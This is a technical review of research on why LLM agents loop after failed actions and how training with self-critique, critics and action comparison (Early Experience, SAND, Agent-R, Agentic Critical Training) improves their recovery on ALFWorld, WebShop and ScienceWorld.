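Woo and colleagues also found that removing a failed call can do harm. When a tool refused access, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped and told the user in 95 per cent of cases. When they deleted the failed exchange and added a note about it to the user's original request, the model stopped in only 2 per cent of cases, even though the note said that retrying would not help. When they kept the exchange and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time. The position of the note seems to matter more than the deletion. Averaged over models and types of error, deleting the exchange and putting the note in a new message scored within 4 points of keeping everything.

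Stronger models do sometimes repeat themselves. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Google's commercial model Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical call at least once in 30 to 45 per cent of question-answering tasks when it planned one step at a time, and in 1.9 to 5.9 per cent when it planned further ahead. The repeats often followed a failed call or an empty result. This doesn't show that copying caused them, since the model may have failed to find a better action at that step.

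In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the history's effect in ALFWorld. They paused runs by Qwen3-8B, inserted failed commands and their error messages into the history, and let the agent continue from the same environment state with the same number of steps left. One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length also lowered the success rate, and for three insertions it accounted for about two thirds of the loss. The failures themselves lowered the rate by a further 1.9 to 3.8 points. This effect is real but modest, and the experiment didn't count repeated commands.

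In ALFWorld, deleting one failure from the history raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, whereas deletion caused Gumaan's agent to loop. The two experiments differ in model, task and timing. The failure deleted in ALFWorld could be several steps back, so the agent didn't necessarily return to the context that had produced it.

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) tested GPT-4o on a simulated puzzle with interlocking parts. With accurate reports of what each action had done, GPT-4o succeeded in 23.3 per cent of trials. When the experimenters reversed 40 per cent of the reports at random, it succeeded nearly three times as often and fell into fewer loops. False reports could hardly have helped it understand the puzzle, so they may have helped by interrupting its loops. However, the link between loops and success is only a correlation.

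### What is left of the imitation explanation

The six models became more likely to repeat a failed call even though Gumaan didn't train any of them on expert trajectories. This behaviour can therefore arise without cloning an agent on failure-free demonstrations. Li and colleagues' finding that their software agents looped more before cloning than after it is consistent with this.

Imitation in a broader sense could still be a cause. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning, and pretraining teaches a model to continue text that others wrote, so Ortega and colleagues' argument applies to both. Cloning on failure-free trajectories might also leave an existing tendency to copy uncorrected, or strengthen it. Gumaan's method could settle this with a fairly simple experiment. A developer would measure $G$ in one model before cloning, then clone one copy on demonstrations without failures and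 another on demonstrations that include failures and recoveries, and measure $G$ again in both. If hidden failures are the cause, $G$ should be clearly lower in the first copy. The test should include errors the model made itself, since results from scripted errors can be misleading.

A developer can also train an agent directly against loops. *DeLoop* (2026), for example, treats the agent's own looping action as the rejected answer and the first later action that breaks the loop as the preferred one.

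A short history window could make loops worse. If an agent sees only its last two steps and has just failed twice with the same command, as in the cloth run, the history it sees contains only that failed command. After another repeat, only the step counter in the prompt changes, so an agent that always picks its most likely action will probably pick the same one again.

Copying is a poor explanation for why the agent bought the overpriced shirt, because its history contained no earlier purchase to copy.

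## Training on written reflections: Early Experience, SAND, Agent-R and separate critics

The shirt agent would have avoided its mistake by comparing $55 with $50 before it clicked "Buy Now". Developers can try to get an agent to make this comparison by having it write a self-critique, an evaluation of its own action against the task and the current state.

A developer can get a model to critique actions in three ways. The first is to ask for the critique in the prompt at run time, without changing the model's parameters. The second is to collect written critiques and train the model to copy them, with the same token-by-token loss as behavioural cloning. The third is to reward the model for reaching the correct judgement and let it find its own reasoning, as Liu and colleagues do in Agentic Critical Training.

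### Asking for a critique at run time

Researchers prompted agents to reflect on their mistakes before they trained them to do so. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, an agent that has failed a task writes down what went wrong, and this note goes into the prompt for its next attempt. Early Experience cites later studies, including one by Huang and colleagues, that found such methods often fail when the model gets no outside feedback such as a reward.

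Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Lighthouse of Language*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct criticise its own candidate actions at every step. Its average score over WebShop, ScienceWorld and TextCraft (a game of crafting items from *Minecraft*) fell from 12.65 to 10.19. The score of a copy they had fine-tuned on expert trajectories fell much further, from 51.66 to 34.13. Reflexion also lowered the untrained model's score slightly.

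Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) got better results with Reflexion in *Agent-Reflex*. It raised Qwen3-8B's average on five tool-use benchmarks from 40.2 to 44.7, though the score on one of them fell from 11.4 to 6.8. They attribute the weakness of prompted critique to the same model both failing and writing the critique, which therefore rarely contradicts a tool result that looks well formed but is wrong.

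### Early Experience

Early Experience moves the critique into training and gives the model facts to base it on:

1. Take a state $s_i$ from an expert trajectory, along with the expert's action $a_i$.
2. Sample $K$ alternative actions $a_i^1, \ldots, a_i^K$ from the model before fine-tuning it.
3. Execute the expert's action and each alternative, and record the state that follows. Call these $s_{i+1}$ and $s_i^1, \ldots, s_i^K$.
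4. Train the model on these outcomes, either by predicting them or by explaining them.

The method needs no reward, because an error message or a changed page already carries information about the action.

Training the model to predict the outcomes is "implicit world modeling". The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWM}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j)$$

and ordinary cloning on the expert's actions follows. In an ALFWorld example, the agent has to put two books on a bed and is standing at a desk with three books on it. The command "examine drawer 1" returns "Nothing happens.", and the model learns to predict this reply. It gets practice in working out which commands will fail from where it stands.

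In the other version, self-reflection, the same model reads the expert's action, the alternatives and all their outcomes, and writes an explanation $c_i^j$ of why the expert's action was better. Training then uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SR}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(c_i^j, a_i \mid s_i)$$

together with the ordinary expert data. The outcomes helped to produce the explanation, but they are missing from the input here. The model has to learn to write the explanation from $s_i$ alone, as it will at run time.

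Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a shopper on a 20-dollar budget. The expert clicks on a 15-dollar blue shirt, and the alternative is a 30-dollar red one. The explanation is that the red shirt is over budget, while the blue one meets both the style requirement and the price limit. An agent that had learned to write such explanations and act on them would not have bought the 55-dollar shirt.

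The experiments covered eight environments and three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Both versions beat imitation in all 24 combinations. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Environment | Imitation | Predicting outcomes | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
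| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The SearchQA score measures overlap with the correct answer, and the other figures are success rates. Some individual gains are small. The ALFWorld scores are consistent with a test of 128 tasks, which would mean self-reflection solved six more than imitation, a difference of about one standard error. The WebShop gain and the consistency across environments are more convincing.

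The advantage also remained after the same amount of further training with GRPO. The model that started from imitation then scored 93.8 per cent on ALFWorld, and the one that started from self-reflection scored 98.5. Before any GRPO, in ALFWorld's unfamiliar rooms, the model trained by imitation scored 63.3 per cent, the one trained on self-reflection 72.7 and the one trained to predict outcomes 78.1.

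### What the controls say about grounding

Zhang and colleagues also tried several alternatives to Early Experience with the same Llama model:

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| Imitation, with longer reasoning forced at run time | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| Explanations written without seeing outcomes | 25.0 | 74.2 |
| Direct preference optimization | 53.1 | 82.8 |
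| Self-reflection | 58.2 | 85.2 |

Forcing the cloned model to reason at length badly hurt its performance, probably because its demonstrations had included little reasoning. Direct preference optimization, which used the expert's action as the preferred answer and an alternative as the rejected one, gained about half as much as self-reflection. Its training collapsed within tens of steps, so its scores come from the best checkpoint before the collapse.

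In the most informative control, the model explained the expert's actions without seeing any alternative actions or their outcomes. Training on these ungrounded explanations nearly halved the WebShop score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the explanations contained invented facts. A model asked to justify a click will give a reason whether or not the page supports it, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give more such reasons.

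But this control removes both the alternatives and their outcomes. The model might have written the same explanation without clicking on the 30-dollar shirt, since both prices could be on the results page. A control that kept the alternatives and removed only their outcomes would show what execution adds.

### SAND: running each candidate to the end

Xia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SAND*, made this comparison. Their method begins with a model cloned on expert trajectories, and then works through each expert step:

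1. Sample five actions from the current agent. If all five match the expert's, leave the step as it is.
2. Otherwise, carry out each candidate and let the agent continue until the episode ends.
3. Give the original, untrained model each candidate with its full run and final reward, and have it write a critique.
4. Have that model combine the critiques into one passage that compares the candidates and settles on the expert's action.
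5. Fine-tune the agent on the expert trajectories with these passages added, and repeat the whole process with the new agent.

At run time the agent doesn't sample or execute anything extra. It writes the comparison in one go and then acts.

In one of Xia and colleagues' examples, which is very close to the cloth run, the agent must put a clean egg in a microwave and has just picked up the egg. The cloned agent heads for the microwave, although the egg is still dirty. The SAND agent considers three actions. It writes that the egg may not be clean enough for the microwave and that cleaning it may not work because the agent isn't at the sink yet, then chooses to walk to the sink. Both comments check for state mismatch.

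The ablation used one round of training. This table gives average rewards for Llama-3.1-8B, multiplied by 100:

| Training | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert trajectories | 75.6 | 65.1 | 79.3 | 71.6 |
| Alternatives made up while writing the comparison | 70.3 | 62.0 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| Alternatives sampled but not executed | 78.6 | 73.7 | 85.0 | 86.6 |
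| Full method | 86.6 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 91.8 |

Executing the candidates added 4 to 8 points. With a Qwen model on ALFWorld, execution accounted for the entire gain, since the version without it scored about the same as SFT. Observed consequences therefore improve a critique, but they aren't always essential, because the Llama model clearly improved on SFT without them. The drop to 25.0 in WebShop may be due as much to the missing alternatives as to the missing outcomes.

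When the untrained model generated the alternatives itself, the resulting agent often proposed actions unrelated to the task and sometimes repeated one candidate action until it ran out of context.

After three rounds, the Llama agent scored 94.3 in ALFWorld's familiar rooms and 96.3 in new ones. Its average reward in WebShop was 71.8, up from 65.4 with SFT, though this measure gives partial credit even when the agent buys a shirt that exceeds the price limit. But the agent also wrote more than it did with SFT, using 1,146 tokens per ALFWorld task compared with 498, and 2,254 per ScienceWorld task compared with 800.

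Knowing how the run ended can also lead to critiques that are true when written but teach the agent to assert things it hasn't observed. Suppose a rollout finds the egg in the fridge, so the critique recommends the fridge. At run time, the agent will have to write that recommendation without having looked. Xia and colleagues reduce the risk by asking for general knowledge, such as that eggs are often in refrigerators. Early Experience prompts the model to stay within the information provided, but this information includes the future states. The problem doesn't arise with the price of a shirt, which the agent can see on the page.

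### Agent-R: a critique after the error

Early Experience and SAND both train the agent in states the expert reached. The alternative actions may fail badly, but the model is never trained to act from a history that contains those failures. This is the right training for step 9 of the cloth run, just before the first failed command, but it gives the agent no practice for step 10, just after it.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R*, put the critique after the mistake. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores branching sequences of actions and estimates how good each branch is by playing it to the end several times. The search produces pairs of runs that start the same way and then diverge, one scoring well and the other badly. The agent rereads the bad run and picks out the first action it considers wrong. Yuan and colleagues cut the run just after that action, insert a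 short reflection and attach the rest of the good run. For each such spliced run, training minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r, \tau^g_{\text{rest}} \mid u, \tau^b_{\text{cut}})$$

where $u$ is the task, $\tau^b_{\text{cut}}$ the bad run up to and including the error, $r$ the reflection and $\tau^g_{\text{rest}}$ the good continuation. As in DAgger, the wrong action is part of the input and not of the target. Unlike DAgger, the method needs no expert, because the search supplies the correction.

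Splicing works only if the good run's actions, which continued from a point before the error, also work after it. Yuan and colleagues require the spliced run to earn the same reward as the good one. A failed put command is easy to splice, but a purchase ends the episode, so for the shirt the cut would have to come before the purchase, perhaps at the click on the 55-dollar product.

After three rounds of Agent-R training, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 70.71 across WebShop, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, up from 20.00 before training. The average was 62.36 when the correction was attached only at the end of the bad run, so correcting early helps.

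Another of their tests bears more directly on recovery. Yuan and colleagues took runs in which the original Llama model had scored zero, cut them at a random step and had differently trained agents carry on from there:

| Agent continuing the failed run | WebShop | ScienceWorld | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 24.10 | 35.56 | 8.22 |
| Llama trained only on its own perfect runs | 31.38 | 1.15 | 0.00 |
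| Llama trained with corrections at the end of bad runs | 42.02 | 35.27 | 29.73 |
| Llama trained with Agent-R | 48.22 | 48.79 | 43.24 |

The original model had failed 74 of the 100 TextCraft tasks. The Agent-R model rescued 32 of them, and the model trained on perfect runs rescued none. This is some of the best evidence that error-free demonstrations leave an agent unable to recover. However, a random cut can fall before the decisive mistake, so some rescues may not have required recovering from it. The comparison also doesn't include the original model continuing its own runs, so it can't show whether training on perfect runs removed an ability to recover or just failed to add one.

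Yuan and colleagues also report that the agent got quicker at finding its errors. In WebShop, the first action it marked as wrong came after 11.8 actions on average before training. After two rounds of training, it came after 4.7. This is weaker evidence, because there was no independent record of where the first error was. An agent that had started marking correct actions as wrong would produce the same numbers.

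The gains may not carry over to other settings. When Dong and colleagues reproduced Agent-R with Qwen3-8B and tested it on their five tool-use benchmarks, it averaged 40.1, against 40.2 for the untrained model. Their own method averaged 58.6. It also trains on continuations from the agent's own mistakes, but it generates each one with an environment-specific recovery rule in the prompt. It keeps only the continuations that complete the task, and deletes the rule from the stored input. Removing this component lowered the score on a test with unreliable tools from 45.9 to 41.3. The full method also includes reinforcement learning, so the whole 18-point gain can't be attributed to the reflections.

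### Critics that judge an action before it happens

A critique can prevent a wrong purchase only if it comes before the agent clicks. In Yang and colleagues' method, Critique-Guided Improvement (CGI), a separate model writes the critiques. At each step, an actor proposes five candidate actions. For each one, the critic assesses whether it contributes to the task, whether the environment allows it and whether it wastes steps, and adds a grade and a suggested revision. The actor reads all five critiques and writes the action that the environment will execute.

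Yang and colleagues trained the critic, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on critiques that a stronger model such as GPT-4 wrote with an expert trajectory for reference. They kept only the critiques from runs that succeeded. They then trained the actor, another copy of the same Llama model, on successful runs and on examples of good responses to critiques.

| Actor | Critic | WebShop | ScienceWorld | TextCraft |
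|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 13.49 | 14.48 | 10.00 |
| Untrained | GPT-4o | 17.78 | 33.06 | 46.00 |
| Untrained | Trained critic | 56.80 | 68.51 | 59.00 |
| SFT on expert trajectories | None | 76.12 | 32.85 | 46.00 |
| SFT on expert trajectories | Trained critic | 74.68 | 55.94 | 56.00 |
| Three rounds of SFT on its own successes | None | 78.21 | 41.42 | 55.00 |
| Three rounds of CGI | Trained critic | 76.17 | 78.43 | 68.00 |

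The small critic was far more helpful than GPT-4o, presumably because the critiques it was trained on drew on the expert's solution. The largest gain was on ScienceWorld, but Yang and colleagues write that they sampled 350 simulations for training "from the ScienceWorld test set". If this isn't a slip, overlap with the evaluation may have inflated that gain.

With the same critic, the cloned actor scored 55.94 on ScienceWorld, while the untrained one scored 68.51. Cloning had taught the actor more about the task but seems to have made it less responsive to advice in its input, much as Lin and colleagues' Sokoban models stopped using the command names in their prompts. Training the actor on examples of how to use critiques largely fixed this. Leaving those examples out of the first training round lowered the average score from 68.50 to 50.37.

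In WebShop, the critic did not improve a trained actor's performance. This is disappointing because WebShop is the environment with prices. The critic's three criteria may be part of the reason. Clicking "Buy Now" on a 55-dollar shirt that is over budget is permitted, finishes the task and wastes no steps. A critic would flag the purchase only if it counted the budget as part of the task.

CGI also takes a lot of compute to run. At each step it generates five proposals, five critiques and a final action, which makes eleven pieces of text where an ordinary agent writes one, though it may need fewer steps.

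*CAST*, published in August 2026, uses a critic to train an agent to avoid mistakes such as refunding the wrong purchase in a customer-service task. The method analyses finished runs and uses their outcomes to explain why each action was or wasn't valid, given what the agent could observe at the time. These explanations train the critic, which then helps build the agent's training data. The trained agent can run without the critic, which avoids extra computation at run time.

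*CAST* measures reliability with pass^4, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all four attempts. An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, has a pass^4 of only $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. On retail tasks, Qwen3 models trained with CAST beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B by over 10 per cent, and on telehealth tasks outside the training domain they gained a further 9 per cent.

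A critic that reads only the agent's history can't detect that a clinic has changed its hours since the agent looked them up. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) puts the critic in a copy of the environment and has it check the live state of the apps with its tools before judging. If the critic finds an error, it writes a corrected step, which the agent must run next. This can catch an outdated plan, but it requires a second agent that makes its own tool calls.

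### Whether a copied reflection is one more script

An agent that has learned to search, click and buy without checking the price could also learn to write "this fits the budget" without checking the price. The self-reflection loss doesn't rule this out. For one example it splits into two parts:

$$-\log p_\theta(c, a \mid s) = -\log p_\theta(c \mid s) - \log p_\theta(a \mid s, c)$$

Once the explanation $c$ has named the best action, the second part is easy because the model only has to repeat that action. Nearly all the difficulty is in writing the explanation, and the loss rewards matching the recorded words whether or not they are true.

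This objection applies most strongly to Agent-R. Yuan and colleagues wrote its ten reflections by hand, and the program picks one at random, so the reflection can't describe what went wrong in a particular run. The model may still learn to do something different after an error, which is valuable, but a model can learn this from DAgger's labels without any reflection. The version that corrects only at the end of a run uses the same ten reflections, so comparing it with Agent-R doesn't show whether they help. Training on the same spliced runs with the reflections deleted would test this.

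There is a stronger case for Early Experience and SAND, because their text depends on the state. In the invented shopping data from earlier, ignoring the price raised the loss by only 0.098 nats per decision, since just 2 per cent of pages were over budget. Suppose instead that each explanation says whether some product "exceeds" or "fits" the budget, and that half of the products exceed it. A model that ignores the price can only guess which word comes next, so it loses $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats per explanation, about seven times as much. The alternative actions supply the expensive products that a careful shopper's clicks leave out.

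This works only if the explanations contain the comparison. In a WebShop example that Zhang and colleagues print in full, the user wants blue headphones for under $130 and the page lists a pair for $24.99. The model's explanation includes the limit and the fact that the page shows a price, but no comparison of the two. The reason given for the click is the color.

Predicting outcomes, which involves no written reflection, did as well as self-reflection in WebShop and ALFWorld, so the gain in those environments probably comes from seeing what other actions lead to. The evidence that the written explanation itself helps is stronger in TravelPlanner, where self-reflection did better with all three models.

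The other half of the reply is that the critiques concern the model's own errors. This is true of SAND, which samples new candidates from the current agent in each round. But Early Experience samples from the model before fine-tuning, whose mistakes may differ from the trained agent's. In ALFWorld, Early Experience also replaces any proposed action that the environment wouldn't accept with a random valid one. This would normally remove a put command issued from the wrong place, so the reflections tend to leave out the kind of error that started the cloth loop.

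A fairly simple experiment could show how much an agent relies on its reflections. The experimenter would change the price of the 15-dollar shirt to 25 dollars and keep everything else the same. If the agent still writes that the shirt fits a 20-dollar budget, it is repeating learned wording without checking the price. If it writes that the shirt is too expensive and buys it anyway, it has learned to compare the price with the budget but not to act on the result.

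## Rewarding the right choice between two actions: Agentic Critical Training

A model trained on written reflections gets credit for reproducing an explanation, even if the explanation doesn't fit the current page. Agentic Critical Training (ACT) removes the explanation from the training target. The model compares two actions, reasons in its own words, and gets a reward only for choosing the action the expert took. Liu and colleagues published the method in March 2026 and added a second model in an October revision. The results here are from the October version unless marked as March.

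### How the pairs and the reward work

ACT starts from the same expert trajectories as behavioural cloning:

1. Take a state from an expert trajectory, along with the expert's action.
2. Sample one alternative action in that state from the model as it was before any of this training.
3. If the two actions match, drop the state. Otherwise, keep them as a pair.
4. Show the model the state and both actions in random order, and ask which is better as the next step.
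5. Score the answer and update the model with GRPO.

In the earlier example of an agent at the sink with a clean cloth, half of the model's samples would match the expert's action, walking to the bathtub basin, and produce no pair. Four fifths of the pairs from the other samples would contrast walking there with the put command, which fails from the sink. ACT therefore concentrates training on steps where the model disagrees with the expert, and the model's most frequent mistakes appear most often in the pairs.

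The random order stops the model from scoring well by always picking the first action. The model also has to write out the action it chooses, between two tags, and not just its number. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for the expert's action} \\ 0.1 & \text{for another action the environment would accept} \\ 0 & \text{for an action it would not accept} \\ -0.5 & \text{if the tags are missing} \end{cases}$$

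Liu and colleagues switch off the 0.1 on WebShop, where nobody can list every possible search query.

Suppose the model answers the same question eight times, choosing the expert's action six times and an acceptable alternative twice. The mean reward is 0.775 and the standard deviation is 0.390, so the advantages are

$$\frac{1 - 0.775}{0.390} \approx +0.58 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.1 - 0.775}{0.390} \approx -1.73$$

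The advantages would be the same if the alternative earned 0, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. The 0.1 matters only when a group contains at least three different rewards. For example, if one of the two wrong answers also lacked its tags, the advantages would be 0.55 for the correct answers, −1.11 for the alternative and −2.22 for the answer without tags.

The advantage applies to the reasoning as well as the choice, even though the reward is not based on the reasoning itself. A model that guesses between two actions is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came with the lucky guess. Over many pairs, reasoning that identifies the real difference between the actions should be reinforced more, because it leads to the right choice more often.

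ACT is only a preparatory stage, followed by ordinary imitation of the expert's actions and then, optionally, RL. The finished agent is given the state and writes one action, like any other agent trained by imitation, rather than choosing between two. Unlike SAND or a separate critic, ACT adds no computation at run time, but any benefit has to last through the imitation stage and carry over to a task with a different format.

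### What the label assumes

The reward always counts the expert's action as the better one, which is sometimes wrong. In the ALFWorld walkthrough with the cloth, if the model had proposed going straight to the countertop, ACT would have rewarded it for choosing the expert's fruitless look in the drawer instead. On WebShop, the model's own search query may be as good as the human worker's, but the model gets no reward for choosing it.

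Like the imitation loss, the label doesn't distinguish a harmless detour from a purchase over budget. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the 0.1 does separate acceptable commands from unacceptable ones. But the wrong answers to a question usually all name the same alternative, so the rescaling removes most of that information.

Random order doesn't stop a model from choosing by writing style. The expert and the untrained model may write differently, especially on WebShop, where the expert is a person typing queries, so a model could learn to recognise the human query without reading the rest of the page. To rule this out, one could show the same two actions in two states where the right choice differs, so that a model that checks the state will switch its answer. For example, walking to the basin is better than putting the cloth down when the agent is at the sink, but putting the cloth down is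 better once it reaches the basin.

Thiagarajan, Anirudh and Balaji (2026), in *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?*, did something similar in robotics. They trained a model to judge from images of a scene whether a gripper in a given position would hold an object. It ranked pairs of grasps correctly 86.9 per cent of the time. When they swapped in images of a different scene, accuracy fell to 57.2 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the model had clearly learned to use the images.

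ACT's pairs may well teach the same habit in ALFWorld, since a large set of household tasks should contain both versions of the cloth comparison. Demonstrations alone show only the right action in each state. The best feature of ACT's design is that it adds a plausible wrong action and makes the model choose between the two.

### Task results

For Qwen3-8B, putting ACT before imitation raised success in ALFWorld's familiar rooms from 85.71 to 89.76 per cent. The other two environments allow a comparison at both stages, with and without ACT as the first step:

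| Training of Qwen3-8B | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28.00 | 21.94 |
| ACT, then imitation | 32.00 | 32.85 |
| Imitation, then RL | 39.53 | 30.52 |
| ACT, then imitation, then RL | 42.80 | 34.63 |

On ScienceWorld, ACT followed by imitation did better than imitation followed by RL. On WebShop, however, RL improved on imitation alone by 11.5 points, compared with 4.0 for ACT.

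The second model is Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. ACT added an average of 5.85 points to imitation across both models and the three environments, counting only familiar rooms for ALFWorld. Qwen's average gain, from the figures above, is 6.3 points, so Olmo's must be about 5.4. This is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to one family of models.

With the RL stage included, the average gain from ACT falls to 4.12 points. Olmo's 9.23-point gain on ScienceWorld accounts for more than a third of the total over the six comparisons, and the other five average 3.1 points. Olmo with the full pipeline scored 15.36 points higher on ScienceWorld than the original model prompted to reason, so imitation and RL without ACT had added only about 6 points.

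Liu and colleagues publish a spread with each mean, but it covers only three evaluation runs of a trained model, so it leaves out variation from training and from the choice of tasks. The variation from task choice is easy to estimate. The ALFWorld gain is about 6 tasks out of 140, or roughly one standard error if we treat the two sets of results as independent. The WebShop gain is 20 episodes out of 500, or about 1.4 standard errors. Neither gain would be convincing alone. The case for ACT depends on gains that recur across models and environments, and on the large gain in ScienceWorld.

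Liu and colleagues also compared ACT with supervised reflection, and ACT came out ahead both with and without the RL stage. The March version has detailed ALFWorld figures for two sizes of Qwen3, with Early Experience as the reflection method. The smaller model learned from pairs whose alternatives came from the larger one:

| Training (March version) | 4B, familiar rooms | 4B, new rooms | 8B, familiar rooms | 8B, new rooms |
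|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 50.71 | 29.85 | 56.43 | 50.00 |
| ACT only | 71.43 | 62.69 | 72.86 | 72.39 |
| Imitation | 85.00 | 83.58 | 85.71 | 82.84 |
| Early Experience | 88.57 | 88.06 | 87.86 | 85.82 |
| ACT, then imitation | 88.57 | 91.04 | 91.43 | 87.31 |

ACT's lead over Early Experience ranges from zero to five tasks, so it is hard to recommend one over the other on success rates alone. ACT does have a practical advantage, because developers don't have to generate and filter explanations and can reuse one set of pairs for several models.

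The "ACT only" row is more striking because practice at choosing between two actions, without any imitation, raised the 4B model's success in new rooms from 29.85 to 62.69 per cent. Some of this gain could come from familiarity with the commands. The model has to write out the expert's action in full to earn the reward, so it gets thousands of chances to practise well-formed ALFWorld commands. Even so, the agent became much better at acting without a second candidate to compare.

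### Is it the reward, the pairs or the extra training?

An agent trained with ACT gets more training than one trained without it, and it also sees the alternative actions. Liu and colleagues ran some controls with matched training durations and others with the same pairs. They conclude that the gains come from ACT's objective, not from additional data or training.

The duration controls deal with the simplest objection, but the same-pair controls, described earlier, are less favourable to ACT. Direct preference optimization achieved 57 per cent of ACT's gain on WebShop and 74 per cent on ScienceWorld, and the remaining gap on WebShop is only 7 episodes out of 500.

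Much of the benefit may therefore come from contrasting a good action with a bad one, regardless of the training algorithm. In ALFWorld's new rooms, supervised training on the expert's choice even beat ACT, though by fewer than two tasks.

The written reasoning seems to matter, since ACT's advantage disappeared without it. The model apparently has to work out the comparison during training for what it learns to carry over into later stages.

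A stronger control would run ACT as usual but use a coin flip to decide which of the two actions earns the reward. If the agent still improved, the improvement couldn't be due to learning which actions are better. Liu and colleagues report no such control.

The first is an audit of a related method. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to reason about an ALFWorld state and then predict what the environment would return. In one condition the reward depended on how close the prediction was to the truth. In another it was a coin flip. They then had the models act, with a list of acceptable commands in the prompt:

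| Measure in ALFWorld (%) | Before training | True reward | Coin-flip reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in one attempt | 11.48 | 37.30 | 30.41 |
| Steps where no action took effect | 63.28 | 19.35 | 19.50 |
| Steps spent in repeated cycles | 24.69 | 3.26 | 1.92 |
| Sampled steps that compare several actions | 7.7 | 12.3 | 12.7 |

The coin flip carried no information about the environment, yet it produced nearly three quarters of the improvement in success and the largest drop in looping. The agent also became more likely to compare actions in its reasoning, which might be taken as a sign that critical training had worked. Optimisation alone evidently changed how the model wrote and acted, perhaps by helping it produce valid commands more reliably.

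This result doesn't show that ACT's gains are of the same kind. Che and colleagues started with a weaker agent, trained it on prediction, and didn't add an imitation stage afterwards. ACT's gains remain after imitation, which should already have taught the agent to write valid commands. But the result does mean that if an agent trained with RL loops less and discusses alternatives more, those changes are poor evidence of what the reward taught it.

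The second reason is that such a control can come out well for the method. After teaching their model to judge grasps, Thiagarajan and colleagues threw away the judging format and used the model as the starting point for a robot controller, much as ACT throws away the pairs. They then measured how often the robot succeeded on a set of altered tasks:

| Preparation before training the controller | Success (%) |
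|---|---|
| None | 87.0 |
| Predicting collision and stability | 87.5 |
| Judging on a graded scale, supervised | 88.1 |
| The same, followed by RL on the ranking | 88.8 |
| The full method with labels from other grasps | 82.6 |

The same amount of training with mismatched labels made the controller worse than no preparation, so the benefit came from correct judgement. The graded scale also beat yes-or-no outcomes on the same grasps with every random seed, because it separates a near miss from a hopeless attempt. ACT's label doesn't make this distinction, so ranking several actions by how much harm they do might improve on it.

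### Do the model's choices depend on its reasoning?

An agent could write a sensible comparison and choose on other grounds. Liu and colleagues tested this on 400 pairs by interfering with the text before the choice. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model picked the expert's action:

| Before choosing, the model | After ACT | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| reasons freely | 86.50 | 45.00 |
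| gives no reasoning | 80.75 | 46.25 |
| gets a misleading rationale | 50.75 | 2.25 |

The original model did slightly worse than chance. That makes sense if the alternatives came from the model itself, as they do in training, because it would tend to choose its own suggestions. ACT overcame this tendency in most cases.

Reasoning accounts for a small part of the trained model's accuracy. Without it, the model still got 80.75 per cent right, so it could use most of what it had learned about these pairs without writing out its reasoning. A misleading rationale had a much larger effect, lowering the trained model's accuracy by 35.75 points, or 143 of the 400 pairs. This shows that the text before a choice can change the choice.

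The original model followed the misleading rationale almost every time, while the trained model resisted it in about half of the pairs. An agent that had learned to weigh the actions separately might still turn back from a 55-dollar shirt after its own reasoning began with "this fits the budget", whereas one that only repeats learned phrases and then follows them would not. The test gives the model the expert's action as one of two options, but an agent in the middle of a task has to think of the better action itself.

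Training without reasoning gave no benefit, but removing the reasoning after training did little damage. Both results make sense if reasoning is mainly useful during training, because it gives GRPO different lines of argument to reward or discourage. What the model learns this way can then shape which action it prefers, even when it doesn't reason first.

### The agent that recovered the spoon

Liu and colleagues' main example of recovery is a chore similar to the cloth run. The agent has to clean a spoon and put it on the dining table. It cleans the spoon at the sink and then, at step 5, tries to put it on the table without leaving the sink. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." The agent repeats the command at steps 6 and 7 and gets the same message.

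Before step 8, the agent reviews its actions and notes that it tried twice to put the spoon down without effect. It works out that it is still at the sink and must go to the dining table first, then issues that command. It wasted three steps, compared with the more than 30 that the cloned agent spent on one failed action.

This is about as good a description of the agent's behavior as a single run can give. The agent's reasoning refers to the failures, gives the correct reason for them, and leads to an action that fits. That reasoning depended on a reasonably long history, because the agent inferred its location from having cleaned the spoon at the sink four steps earlier. With a two-step window, it would have seen only two failed put commands. The prompt in the March version also lists the commands ALFWorld will accept, and putting the spoon on a distant table shouldn't be among them. The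 agent therefore had a second way to notice the problem, though its printed reasoning doesn't mention the list.

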